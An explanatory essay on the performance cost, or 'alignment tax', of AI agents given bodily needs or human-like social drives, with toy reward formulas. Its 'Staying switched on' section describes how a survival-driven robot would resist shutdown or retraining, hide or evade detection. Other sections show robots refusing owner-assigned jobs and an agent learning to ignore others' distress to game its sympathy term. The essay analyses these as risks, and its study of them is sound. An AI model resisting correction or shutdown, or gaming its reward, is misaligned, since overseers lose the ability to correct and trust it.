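# Would developers adopt AI agents with bodily needs or built-in social drives? Performance costs under commercial and military competition

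## The two designs and what it means for them to compete

An AI agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers mostly keep such agents safe by training them on human feedback, filtering their output and having people monitor them. Two proposals would go further and give the agent its own motives for treating people well. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, suggests building machines with a fragile internal state that they must maintain, as living things do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that researchers should work out which circuits in the human brain produce compassion and concern for approval. His *Social drives 1* (2025) describes the drives that a designer might then copy into an AI.

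Either design could work as its inventors hope and still go unused. An agent that protects itself, or that dislikes upsetting people, may decline work that another agent would do, and a company or army with rivals may buy the other agent instead. Nobody has yet put either kind on the market against a leading AI product, so the evidence is indirect and comes from arguments, simulations, laboratory experiments, and the history of products and weapons that raised a similar choice.

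### One delivery, three robots

A hypothetical delivery robot is crossing a city one evening with a parcel due in ten minutes. Its route leads through a flooded underpass, and an elderly man has fallen on the pavement near the entrance.

An unconstrained agent is one that its makers optimised for the task alone, with neither bodily needs nor social drives. A delivery robot of this kind tries only to maximise deliveries. It may still avoid some dangers, because a robot ruined by water can't make later deliveries, but it will enter the water whenever the expected deliveries justify the risk. It will pass the man unless stopping helps with deliveries. A robot with bodily needs is more likely to turn back at the water, and one with social drives is more likely to stop for the man.

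These differences start in the reward function, the part of a learning agent that scores outcomes and so shapes what the agent comes to want. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) the agent tries an action, the reward function returns a number for the result, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely in future. A toy reward function can cover all three robots:

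score = P − a × |b − b\*| + s × F + t × O

Here P is the number of parcels delivered, b is the battery charge, and b\* is the charge the robot should have. F is how the people nearby seem to feel, and O is what they seem to think of the robot. The designer chooses the weights a, s and t. If all three are zero, the robot is unconstrained. Setting a above zero gives it a need, and setting s and t above zero gives it social drives.

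Suppose crossing the underpass gains the robot one extra parcel and leaves its battery 30 percentage points further from its set value. If a is 0.05, the crossing scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the robot learns to go around. If a is 0.02, the crossing scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the robot learns to cross. The developer sets a, so the same design can produce a timid robot or a bold one, and most of the argument about competition depends on this choice.

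### Machines with something to lose

Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal states, such as temperature or blood chemistry, within limits that keep the organism alive. Man and Damasio, both at the University of Southern California, object that people who build intelligent machines define intelligence as achieving goals but leave open whose goals these are. They argue that a machine should have a standing goal of self-preservation, with something like feelings as a guide to how well it is doing. They cite an early precursor, W. Ross Ashby's homeostat of 1954, a device that could to some extent restore its own stability.

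The proposal needs a machine that can be harmed. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports Man and Damasio's view that a robot has no use for feelings if people keep it supplied with the right current and a comfortable temperature, because it never needs repair. They therefore looked to soft robotics, where a flexible skin full of sensors could detect a cut and trigger a repair. They also expected such machines to work better across a range of environments.

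An agent whose reward depends on keeping such variables near set values is a homeostatic agent, and the toy formula with a positive a describes one. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, objected that earlier "homeostatic" systems were merely told to hold some arbitrary number steady, and that nothing happened to the system itself if the number drifted. They also wanted vulnerability, which the formula leaves out: the degree to which events in the world can damage the agent's own ability to sense, act or learn. Their example is a machine that must tell cups of coffee from cups of beer while taking an occasional drink to regulate its own arousal. If it mistakes one for the other, it becomes worse at judging the next cup. In the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a camera that dims as the battery runs down.

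Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, added more formal definitions. They call an agent sensitive to a part of the world if that part can change the agent's sensors, its actuators or its policy for choosing actions. The agent is vulnerable to the extent that this sensitivity threatens its ability to keep going. It is mortal if it can reach a terminal state, in which its actions no longer have any effect and nobody resets it. Most ordinary simulated agents are not mortal in this sense, because the simulation starts again.

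These needs alone don't make a machine kind, since a robot that guards its battery may guard it against people. To address this, Man and Damasio proposed two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy", with an obligatory link between the machine's feelings and those of others. Wiring an agent so that another's internal distress counts as its own is known as homeostatic coupling. In the toy formula, it would add a second penalty for somebody else's b. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) claimed that vulnerable, fully empathic AI is necessary to prevent "sociopathic robots". The 2025 paper relies less on a wired-in link and more on the expectation that vulnerable agents that depend on one another will discover that keeping others in working order also keeps their own options open. The two versions could reduce performance by different amounts, because a wired-in link operates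 even when helping doesn't benefit the agent, while a discovered one might not.

### Drives copied from people

Byrnes starts from the idea that the human brain runs something like reinforcement learning, with a reward function that scores pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and that includes dozens of other innate drives. *Social drives 1* separates rewards, innate drives and desires, which everyday language tends to blur. A reward is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. An innate drive is a circuit that produces such signals. A desire, such as wanting world peace or a nap, is learned when an idea is active just before a reward and so comes to seem good in itself.

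The distinction matters for design because, on his account, a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. If a delivery robot picked up kind habits from its trainers but its reward function counted only parcels, it would gradually unlearn those habits on the job. This is the reason for proposing to put a social drive into the reward function itself. A social drive is a built-in term that responds to other people's feelings or opinions.

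Byrnes thinks that a single hypothesised circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep parts of the brain, accounts for much of human compassion, spite, status-seeking and norm-following. Its effect depends on whether the brain currently treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us. With friends and people we admire, the circuit produces Sympathy Reward, which makes their happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant to us, and Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when they think well of us. With enemies, it makes us enjoy their suffering and like picking fights. A designer would presumably keep the friendly responses and weaken the hostile ones, if the two can be separated cleanly. In the formula, s corresponds to Sympathy Reward and t to Approval Reward.

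Byrnes treats it as an open question whether anyone can or should install these drives in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the broad competence of a person). So far he has mainly tried to understand them. The social-drives design is therefore still a research direction, and a less developed one than the bodily-needs design, which has small working examples.

The two designs should also hurt performance in different situations. A bodily need interferes when a job threatens the machine, and a social drive interferes when a job makes somebody suffer or disapprove. For a software agent that negotiates contracts, unlike the delivery robot, the first problem nearly disappears because the agent has hardly any body to put at risk. The second may get worse, because the other party has a good reason to look hurt by a low offer.

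### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra cost of a safe system compared with an unsafe one that does the same job. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano on 29 August 2019, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Besides money, the cost includes extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance, according to *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place.

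Suppose an unconstrained delivery robot costs $300 a day to run and delivers 100 parcels, or $3.00 a parcel. A robot with needs costs the same but turns back from bad routes and recharges early, so it delivers 80, at $3.75 a parcel. The tax is 0.75 / 3.00, or 25 per cent. If the robot with needs were just as good, the tax would be zero, and nobody would have a commercial reason to buy the unconstrained one. But suppose a hospital needs blood brought through the flooded underpass tonight and the robot with needs won't go in. Buying more of them doesn't help, so the tax for that job is infinite, even if the average over the year is 25 per cent.

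The figures also depend on which costs are counted. If the unconstrained robot needs $100 a day in repairs because it keeps driving into water, and the cautious one needs $20, their daily costs become $400 for 100 parcels and $320 for 80. Both then cost $4.00 a parcel, so the tax is zero, and slightly higher repair bills for the unconstrained robot would make it negative. The idea of a negative tax has already come up in the field: LessWrong's *alignment tax* page lists a September 2024 essay titled "The case for a negative alignment tax". Man and Damasio's claim that their machines would cope with more environments amounts to saying that the tax on needs could be negative in the right surroundings.

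The forum contributors markovial and Dakara summarise two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. The companies and governments involved can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. The first is less reliable under competition, and *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay on AI products that embarrassed their makers, plausibly explains why. Precautions delay a product, raise its price or make it perform worse. Before anything goes wrong, a developer mostly sees that a rival is faster and that the precautions may prove unnecessary. Afterwards, YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon probably wished they had taken precautions, if only to avoid the bad publicity.

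### Dials, and who sets them

In October 2021 Byrnes described this problem as a dial running from "more safe but less capable" to "less safe but more capable." He thought such dials were bad but unavoidable, so people shouldn't reject a safety proposal merely for having one. He gave mundane examples. Testing a system before release makes it safer, and some testing also makes it better, but past a certain point it uses staff time and computers that could have gone into the next model. Requiring human approval of each plan slows an AI down and rules out plans that people can't understand. Internet access, money and extra computers make a system more capable and its failures harder to contain. An AI that sticks closely to laws and customs does less damage but also passes up some actions that would have been very good.

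He expected some people to turn the dial towards capability because they are ambitious, competitive or optimistic, and others because they are desperate to stop climate change, save a dying child or keep a failing company from laying off thousands. No insurance scheme makes a developer bear the full social cost of a catastrophe, and he doubted that one could. Costly insurance might just push the research to a country that didn't require it.

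Byrnes first asked whether a proposal's tax is infinite, meaning that an unsafe AI could carry out plans that a safe one couldn't manage with any amount of extra time, money or computing. A proposal with an infinite tax could still be viable if the safe AI remained good enough to do advanced safety research. If the tax is finite, he wrote, lower is better. He hoped that a low tax would combine with people's selfish interest in keeping their own AI under control, and with some legal or coordinating mechanism that he left blank in his list.

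Koen Holtman, replying to the essay, agreed that the dials are inevitable but disputed "the lower the better". He thought the blank mattered most. People who work on governance want a dial that they can force selfish actors to use, by law or by treaty, so an inspector must be able to tell when someone has turned it the wrong way. He considered the burden on selfish actors secondary, since they will complain about any rule. Byrnes accepted the point about inspection and added it to his essay, but he still wanted a low tax. A tax of 0.1 per cent gets better compliance than one of 80 per cent under the same enforcement, and he thought watertight enforcement of AGI research especially unlikely, since people could do it in a basement or on a barge.

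Byrnes seems right that cost still matters wherever enforcement is weak, and in military procurement it may be very weak. But Holtman's point reveals a difference between the two designs that a cost comparison would miss. An inspector could probably check whether a robot's camera dims when the battery is low. Checking that a company hasn't secretly lowered s from 0.5 to 0.05 would require access to its training code, or behavioural tests that the company might have prepared for. A company could lower a, the weight on a need, just as easily in secret, so the advantage, if there is one, comes from the vulnerable hardware.

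### Four things a buyer may care about

"Competitive" can mean several things. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, the expense of the alignment work, and the delay before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date. It rates proposals to train advanced AI to have human values as strong on performance, fairly good on cost and weak on date. Delay mainly affects the developer. For whoever buys or deploys the finished agent, four properties are worth distinguishing.

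Peak capability is the agent's best performance at its task in familiar conditions. For the delivery robot, that's parcels per day on dry streets. Running cost is the money, energy, computing and human attention each unit of work takes, and it will tend to be higher for a robot that stops to recharge early or to comfort strangers. Reliability in unfamiliar conditions is how well performance holds up when the streets flood or customers change their habits. Obedience to the owner is whether the agent follows the owner's orders, including those that endanger the agent or hurt somebody else.

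Peak capability and reliability should be judged separately because a design can be worse on one and better on the other. Man and colleagues found that a small image-classifying network with needs did slightly worse than a conventional one when the rules stayed fixed, but far better when the rules changed quickly. Based on that result, a buyer running a stable warehouse could choose the conventional design, while one working in disaster zones could choose the design with needs.

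The value of obedience is harder to judge. Owners usually want more of it, but they don't want a robot that hands over a parcel to anyone who sounds authoritative. The needs design has an obvious problem here, because a machine that values its own survival may not want to be switched off. Man and colleagues acknowledge the risk, asking "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?", and rely on empathy as the safeguard. With social drives, much depends on whose approval the robot seeks. A robot that wants its owner's approval could be very obedient, while one that wants everybody's could stall when a pedestrian gets angry at it.

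The unconstrained agent is an idealised rival for all four comparisons. Companies train today's leading models to refuse some requests and follow certain norms of conduct, and customers buy them anyway. The human feedback, researcher time and computing that Leike lists under development taxes are already ordinary business expenses. A developer deciding whether to add needs or social drives would therefore compare the result with a product that already has limits. The extra tax could be smaller than the 25 per cent in the parcel example, or larger if the new limits came on top of the old ones.

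## Arguments about what bodily needs would cost or add

Supporters of giving AI agents bodily needs expect the needs to make the agents more capable as well as kinder. If they are right, a developer might add needs just to get ahead of rivals, and the agents would behave better as a result.

Science News reports that Man and Damasio regard advanced thought as an outgrowth of abilities that evolved to keep bodies alive. They suspect that a robot concerned with its own survival would invent solutions where an ordinary robot needs a rule written in advance. Evolutionary history gives this idea some support, but every animal regulates its body and very few can plan a delivery route, so bodily needs can't be the whole explanation. Evolution also could favour creatures only through survival and reproduction, whereas a developer can reward a machine for delivering parcels.

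In 2023 Christov-Moore and colleagues argued on safety grounds that work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise feelings and perform a suitable response, but overlooks affect, which would make another's pain matter to the machine. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable from Damasio's university, quotes Damasio making a similar point, that an empathic AI must behave as if harm to others were happening to itself. Affect may be the surest protection, but the 2023 paper goes too far in claiming that it is necessary, since a robot without feelings would also avoid driving into people if it had a reliable rule against doing so.

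### From mortality to adaptability

Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument for a gain in performance. They argue that an agent that is part of the world it acts on, and that drifts towards breakdown unless it acts, needs a drive to maintain itself. The best way to do that over a long period is to keep many possible futures open, which requires understanding cause and effect, including in the agent's own body. This causal knowledge carries over to new conditions better than habits learned for a single task. Because other agents can open up or close off those futures, the agent also has a reason to look after other agents.

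The risk of breakdown doesn't by itself create a drive to avoid it. A toaster, for example, drifts towards breakdown without acting to prevent it. Natural selection supplied the drive in animals, and a designer would have to supply it in a machine. But even the unconstrained robot avoids some dangers because they would prevent later deliveries. If it expects to make 200 more deliveries, worth 1 each, it would lose 200 by being destroyed. Simulations that restart after every failure can hide part of this loss from the agent, but a developer could correct that without giving the robot a need.

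Christov-Moore and colleagues call the ability to influence one's future "empowerment". In the simplest case, where every action has a certain outcome, it is the base-two logarithm of the number of different situations the agent can bring about, measured in bits. A robot that can reach eight places has three bits, and a wrecked robot, which can't change its situation, has zero. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid wrecks, but more options don't always mean more safety. A robot can reach more places from a busy crossroads than from a locked depot, but a lorry is more likely to hit it there. They argue in their 2025 paper that the time horizon matters. Over several years the depot's charger may fail, and a robot that knows where the other chargers are will survive. That seems plausible in a disaster zone and much less so in a warehouse where staff repair the charger. Another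 drawback for an owner is that work reduces the robot's options. A robot that takes a parcel across the river can't be anywhere else that afternoon, so it needs a reason other than empowerment to go.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, gave mathematical support for the link between causal knowledge and adaptability. They measured an agent's performance by regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy. They proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to the process that generates its data must have learned an approximate causal model. To prove this, they considered what the agent would choose under many mixtures of these changes and found the points at which its choice switches. From those points, they could work out which variables cause which, and how strongly. They also proved the converse, that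 an agent with a good causal model can find good policies after a change, and that small errors in the model cause proportionately small regret.

Richens and Everitt's result doesn't depend on the agent having a body or fearing death. It holds for almost any utility function, so even a machine that sorts parcels would need a causal model to sort them well under enough different conditions. The variety of conditions forces the agent to learn causes, and a developer can supply variety by training a robot in a hundred simulated cities. Mortality might still help if the effort to stay alive exposes an agent to more variety than its trainers would think of. The theorems can't be used to tell whether it would for robots, because they cover only tasks in which the decision doesn't alter the part of the world that determines the outcome. They apply to choosing whether to pack parcels in waterproof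 bags, since the bags don't affect the rain, but not to driving through a city.

The argument for care is weaker. The expectation that agents will look after those they depend on works best when their partners are useful. The same is true of a second idea from Christov-Moore and colleagues, that an agent with no sharp boundary between itself and the world may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The elderly man lying near the underpass can't recharge the robot or clear its route, so neither idea fits his case well. The paper limits the benefits of cooperation to "sufficiently interdependent" settings, but it also cites a simulation that counts against waiting for care to emerge. In that simulation, reported in Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), agents helped a partner only when its distress directly changed their own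 internal state, not when they could merely observe it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) adds that competitive agents may use a good model of somebody else's mind for their own purposes. A developer who wants care would probably have to pay for homeostatic coupling as well as the needs.

### How a need becomes a reward

How far a need holds a robot back depends on how the designer turns it into a reward. The standard method comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who wanted to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. They treat an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar. Drive is the distance between that point and the ideal one, the set point, and an outcome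 is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive. For a robot with battery charge b and motor temperature c, the formulas are

D = (|b\* − b|^n + |c\* − c|^n)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

Here b\* and c\* are the set points, and the designer chooses n and m.

If n is 4, m is 2 and the temperature is exactly right, D is the square of the battery's shortfall. Suppose the set point is 90 per cent and the shortfall is measured in units of ten percentage points. A robot at 60 per cent then has a shortfall of 3 and a drive of 9. Charging to 80 per cent lowers its drive to 1 and earns it a reward of 8. Charging from 90 to 100 per cent would earn −1, because going past the set point also counts as a deviation.

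With these settings, a delivery that uses ten points of charge raises the robot's drive by 1 if it starts at 90 per cent, but by 7 (from 9 to 16) if it starts at 60 per cent. One unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the motor is three units too hot, charging from 60 to 80 per cent earns only about 3.7 instead of 8. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) applies the method to an agent without a robot body, which deals with its partners through language and has health as its internal state.

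The formulas don't reward deliveries. A delivery robot with no other source of reward has no reason to leave the depot once its charge and temperature are right, and each delivery leaves it slightly worse off. The developer could make deliveries a need, with a set point of 100 a day, but the robot would then stop working at 100. Some safety researchers might like that limit, but a logistics company probably wouldn't.

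*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) describes an agent whose reward is its task reward minus λ times a bodily cost, where λ sets how much the body matters relative to the job. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for a collapse of the internal state. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that unless the cost rises without limit as the danger grows. If the bodily term is 20, for example, the agent still gains by doing a job worth 30.

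Two developers could also both advertise a robot with needs but build very different machines, depending on whether the robot is penalized for a deficit once or continuously. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, a robot that drops one unit below its set point and stays there receives a single penalty of 1. Under the subtraction rule, with λ and the bodily cost both equal to 1, it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a step, those penalties add up to 10.

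The robot's caution depends on the choice of n and m. Suppose the robot is one unit short and must choose between a route that certainly uses one more unit and a route that uses either none or two, with equal chances. The certain route leaves it two units short, with a drive of 4. The gamble leaves it one or three units short, with a drive of 1 or 9, an average of 5. The robot therefore prefers the certain route, although both use the same charge on average. Keramati and Gutkin found the same preference in a simulation, and they argue that it protects organisms from rare shortages that could kill them. The preference arises when n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. If n and m are equal and the battery is the only need, both routes leave an average drive of 2 and the robot has no preference.

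This caution may work against the adaptability that proponents expect. In another of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that started 30 units from its set point never went more than 40 units from it in a million trials. An animal needs to turn back long before it dies, but a robot that turns back from every flooded street learns very little about floods. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that danger directs learning to where it matters. They treat "stress", meaning predicted trouble that the agent can't immediately resolve, as a signal that the agent should revise its model of the world or its policy. That might make up for some of the lost exploration, although the robot would still have to get close enough to the water to encounter something it didn't predict.

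### Upkeep, and what a robot is worth to itself

Ordinary robots already need to recharge, and Candia-Rivera points out that some monitor their energy and adjust their movements to save it. Bodily needs would add only the further burdens, such as more frequent stops and the computing required to track an internal state. Candia-Rivera concedes the computing load and compares it to the redundancy in genes and brains, which uses resources but makes organisms more robust. The soft skin would be a further expense, and a metal robot can do without it because, as Science News notes, paper cuts aren't a concern for it.

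Vulnerability can also reduce performance directly. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to build it into simulated agents, such as sensors that lose precision as damage accumulates, motors that weaken as energy runs down, computers that slow down with heat, and memories that fade or vanish at random. These are meant to give the agent something to protect, but a product engineer would see most of them as faults to fix before release.

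The larger cost arises when the robot and its owner disagree about what the robot is worth. Suppose a job pays 10 and carries a 5 per cent risk of destroying the robot, which costs 100 to replace. The owner's expected loss is 5, so the job is worth taking. If the robot values itself at 300, its expected loss is 15 and it refuses. For this fee the owner would accept any risk below 10 per cent, but the robot would accept only risks below 3.3 per cent.

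Suppose there are 100 such jobs, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent. If the robot did them all, the owner would make an average of 5 a job after paying for replacements, or 500 in total. If the robot could choose, it would do only the safest 33 or so, for a profit of about 280. It would do a third of the work and earn 56 per cent of the possible profit, because the jobs it refused would be the least profitable.

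If the robot valued itself at 100, this cost would disappear. A robot that values itself too little also costs its owner money. At 50, it would accept a job with a 15 per cent risk, on which the owner loses 5 on average. A need could therefore raise profits by correcting a robot that was rewarded for parcels but ignored its own repair bills. It could also suit owners of equipment very hard to replace, and Christov-Moore and colleagues mention space missions. It would be least useful to an army that buys drones expecting to lose them.

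But the developer can't simply set the robot's value to 100 if the argument from mortality is to work. Under the 2025 paper's definition, destruction is final for a mortal agent even if somebody outside could restore the machine. An owner with spare hardware and last night's backup loses much less than the robot does. The developer could train the robot to take the backup into account, which would move its valuation towards the owner's, but the robot would then no longer be mortal in the sense the argument needs. So the more the design relies on mortality to produce learning and care, the harder it probably is to make the robot value itself as its owner does.

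### Staying switched on

Resisting shutdown is a more serious way for a robot to go against its owner's wishes than refusing a dangerous job. If the owner would gain 50 by scrapping an old robot and the robot would lose 300, the robot does better by hiding or making itself difficult to replace. Retraining could cause the same conflict. A robot that learned to accept riskier jobs would be more likely to reach a terminal state, so a robot with a strong need to survive has a reason to avoid the retraining. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown for misconduct might only encourage it to evade detection. Needs would strengthen both the threat and the incentive to evade detection.

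Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares priorities with people. The first claim may be right, but it offers little reassurance to a developer whose current product has no strong motive to stay on. Shared priorities are also weak grounds for expecting an agent to accept correction, since people share many priorities and still fight when their survival is at stake.

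Man and Damasio rely on empathy here. If homeostatic coupling made the robot count its owner's gain at full value, it would weigh the owner's 50 against its own 300 and still resist shutdown. To accept shutdown, it would have to count the owner's interests more than six times as heavily as its own. Alternatively, the developer could leave shutdown out of the penalty, so that the robot avoided deep water but not the off switch. The robot would then have to distinguish an authorised shutdown from every other way of being stopped, including a thief pulling out the battery.

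### If the machine can suffer

Deliberately giving an AI bodily needs also raises the moral problem that it might suffer. In Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio says that a computer with homeostatic regulation, able to sense deviations in its own state, would be on the way to having feelings. Novelli points out in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!* that many moral theories would grant moral standing to an AI with phenomenal states, which are states that feel like something from the inside. Because nobody has direct, incontrovertible evidence of any mind but their own, Novelli proposes judging machines by their behaviour. By that test, a robot that guards a damaged limb would seem more likely to suffer than one that ignores the damage.

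Candia-Rivera, who works on these systems, treats regulation of an internal state as an engineering method and says that it doesn't imply subjective experience. A developer could take the same position, though it would then be awkward to advertise the machine as truly caring.

If the owner accepts that the robot can suffer, the job calculation changes. Suppose the owner counts the robot's destruction as a harm worth 200, on top of the 100 for a replacement. The owner's total is then 300, the same as the robot's, and both would refuse the job. But a rival with an unfeeling robot could still take it. A law protecting robots that can suffer would have a similar effect, and it might also restrict when owners could scrap or retrain them. Customers might object to sending them into danger at all. Training could be worse than use, since a developer who wants agents to learn from mortal danger may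 have to let a great many fail before selling one.

### Keeping the adaptability and dropping the caution

A developer who believes the claims about adaptability will want to keep it without the refusals. The internal signal doesn't have to make a robot cautious and can also make it explore more. Candia-Rivera describes a setting called temperature, which governs how often an agent picks something other than its highest-rated option. Suppose a robot rates a familiar road at 2 and an untried one at 1. At a temperature of 1, it takes the familiar road 73 per cent of the time. If a low battery cuts the temperature to 0.25, that share rises to 98 per cent. If a low battery instead raises the temperature to 4, the share falls to 56 per cent.

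Designers can also adjust the discount rate. Suppose the robot is at 60 per cent charge, with n at 4 and m at 2. It can charge to 80 per cent at once, for a reward of 8. Or it can finish a delivery first, run down to 40 per cent and then charge to 80, for rewards of −16 and then 24, which also total 8. Without discounting, the two plans are equal, so any reward for the delivery, however small, makes the second plan better. With a discount of 10 per cent a step, the second plan is worth 5.6, so the delivery must add a reward of more than 2.4. Keramati and Gutkin showed that an animal has to discount future rewards to stay stable, because otherwise a detour through a near-fatal shortage is worth as much as the direct path. A robot working among reliable chargers could probably manage with much less discounting than an animal.

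A more radical method would be to train an agent with needs and remove them before sale. Richens and Everitt proved that an accurate causal model lets an agent find the best policies for any utility function that depends on the variables in the model. A developer could therefore let a vulnerable robot learn how floods, crowds and its own motors behave, then keep that knowledge and reward the robot only for delivering parcels. The theorem's restriction to decisions that don't alter the world applies here too, and separating knowledge from motives inside a trained network may be difficult, but the argument from mortality doesn't rule the method out. The care that safety researchers wanted would probably disappear with the needs, just as Byrnes expects a robot to unlearn kind habits on the job.

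Christov-Moore and colleagues partly answer this by attributing some of the gain to sensitivity itself, which they call "both a gift and a curse". An agent that events can reshape can adapt far more than ordinary learning allows, but the same events can ruin it. They regard this trade-off as fundamental. They may be right that a developer can't have the flexibility without some risk of damage, but the robot doesn't have to mind the damage. An owner could accept the risk, keep backups and replace the robots that adapt badly.

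A cheaper version of the design needs no soft skin. Crable reports that Damasio has received a US patent for his idea, and describes it as an AI that treats certain internal variables as its health. Undesired actions upset these variables and good ones steady them, so the agent protects itself by behaving well. The variables resemble the arbitrary numbers that Man, Damasio and Neven criticised in earlier systems. The developer also has to decide what counts as good. If missed deliveries upset a robot's health, its health works as an ordinary reward for delivering parcels.

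## Arguments about what built-in social drives would cost or add

Supporters of bodily needs expect them to make an agent more capable. Byrnes argues only that social drives needn't make an agent less capable. In 2022 he described two paths to a safe AGI. On the "controlled" path, designers decide what the AI should want, such as a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and try to make it want that. On the "social-instinct" path, they choose only the AI's social drives and count on good goals developing from them. He expected such an AI to match what people have achieved in engineering and science, since people have social drives too.

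He also expected competition to favour replacing "joyous, generous" agents with "ruthlessly competitive, selfish" ones. Both expectations can be right, because an agent clever enough to design a vaccine may still lose a contract to a rival that lies about its prices.

### Inventors with and without a conscience

Compassion evidently doesn't stop people from inventing things, but human inventors are weaker evidence for built-in social drives than they seem. Byrnes points out that high-functioning sociopaths can also found companies and do science, using the same mental tricks as everybody else. A developer could therefore conclude that an AI would invent just as well without compassion.

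Byrnes's explanation of why people have Approval Reward is also discouraging for anyone who hopes the drive will give AI agents a net advantage. A perfect planner that wanted allies would be pleasant whenever that helped and stop whenever it didn't, so it would do at least as well as someone who enjoyed being liked. People don't plan that well, and a drive that makes a useful habit feel good in itself helps them keep it up. Byrnes compares this to the role of pain. People who can't feel it, for example because of leprosy, often treat their bodies recklessly even though they know the consequences.

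In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes extends the idea to long-term plans. When an 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class, Byrnes thinks she is motivated mostly by the immediate pleasure of doing something her friends would admire. An AI that directly wanted the distant result would take the class without that pleasure. If he is right, social drives will add less to performance as developers make agents better at planning.

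Social drives may also steer an agent away from plans that look odd. Byrnes's example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. He says most people assume that anyone who claims to do this is lying, because they rarely meet people who pursue distant results through a plan that others frown on. A delivery company's equivalent might be sending half its robots across town empty at noon so that they are in place for the evening rush. Customers whose parcels sit in the depot would complain. An agent without social drives would do it if it calculated that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but one that wanted those customers' approval might not.

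### Keeping the kindness and leaving out the spite

Byrnes's most detailed account of what he would put into an AI is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (8 July 2026). Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous, because an AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap them to tables and drip heroin into them. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this, because most of us take pride in respecting what others want. Sympathy that is too strong overwhelms that pride, and sympathy that is too weak does nothing. Byrnes infers that there are useful settings in between, but he doesn't know where. In the toy formula, a developer would have to find a workable s and t by trial, while a rival with neither term could deliver parcels without that search.

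He would leave out the circuit's two hostile rewards, which he calls Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. They operate only towards enemies, so a programmer could disable them by setting the AI to treat everybody permanently as a friend. He isn't worried that such an AI would let bullies win, since sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason to fight them. But he doubts whether its sympathy would work well, because the circuit relies on briefly simulating the other person's feelings, and an agent that entirely lacks a major emotion may simulate people badly. He suggests that the AI might need a very low level of spite, or some spite only during training.

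Leaving out the hostile drives could also make an agent less willing to punish cheats. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward couldn't have started the human habit of punishing people who break rules, because nobody wins approval for punishing until the habit exists. Byrnes accepted this and proposed that the habit began in ordinary quarrels. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents must choose one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain shifts towards treating Beth as an enemy, and Alice gets angry and punishes her. Once everyone has noticed that people get angry at what they think is bad, somebody can show that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. An AI trained among people could learn to punish rule-breakers without the anger. But its motive would then be approval, and it might go easy on a cheating supplier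 when nobody whose opinion it valued was paying attention. Researchers can use games between learning agents to test whether agents that don't retaliate survive.

### When looking away pays

Sympathy has a more immediate cost in bargaining. Suppose a software agent buys supplies for its owner and uses the toy formula, counting money saved instead of parcels. A hard line saves 10 and a soft one saves 7. The supplier looks miserable if the agent takes the hard line, so F is −8, and content if it takes the soft one, so F is 0. If s is 0.5, the hard line scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the soft one scores 7, so the agent takes the soft line and its owner saves 3 less. If s is below 0.375, the agent takes the hard line.

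A supplier could fake distress to get a better price from a buying agent with social drives. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that if I care about your feelings, you can influence me with feelings you have or feelings you fake. A supplier with its own AI could test which displays of distress get the best price. A buyer without these drives would concede nothing to such displays, though it might misjudge a supplier who really was about to walk out.

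The agent's third choice is to take the hard line without registering how the supplier feels. F then stays at zero and the score is 10, the highest of the three, so training would teach the agent to look away. Byrnes describes the same habit in people. When a friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, the simplest relief is to think about something else, and we may also persuade ourselves that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter much or is really doing fine. This kind of learning would reduce the alignment tax by removing the care, and the company could still truthfully say that its agent had a sympathy term.

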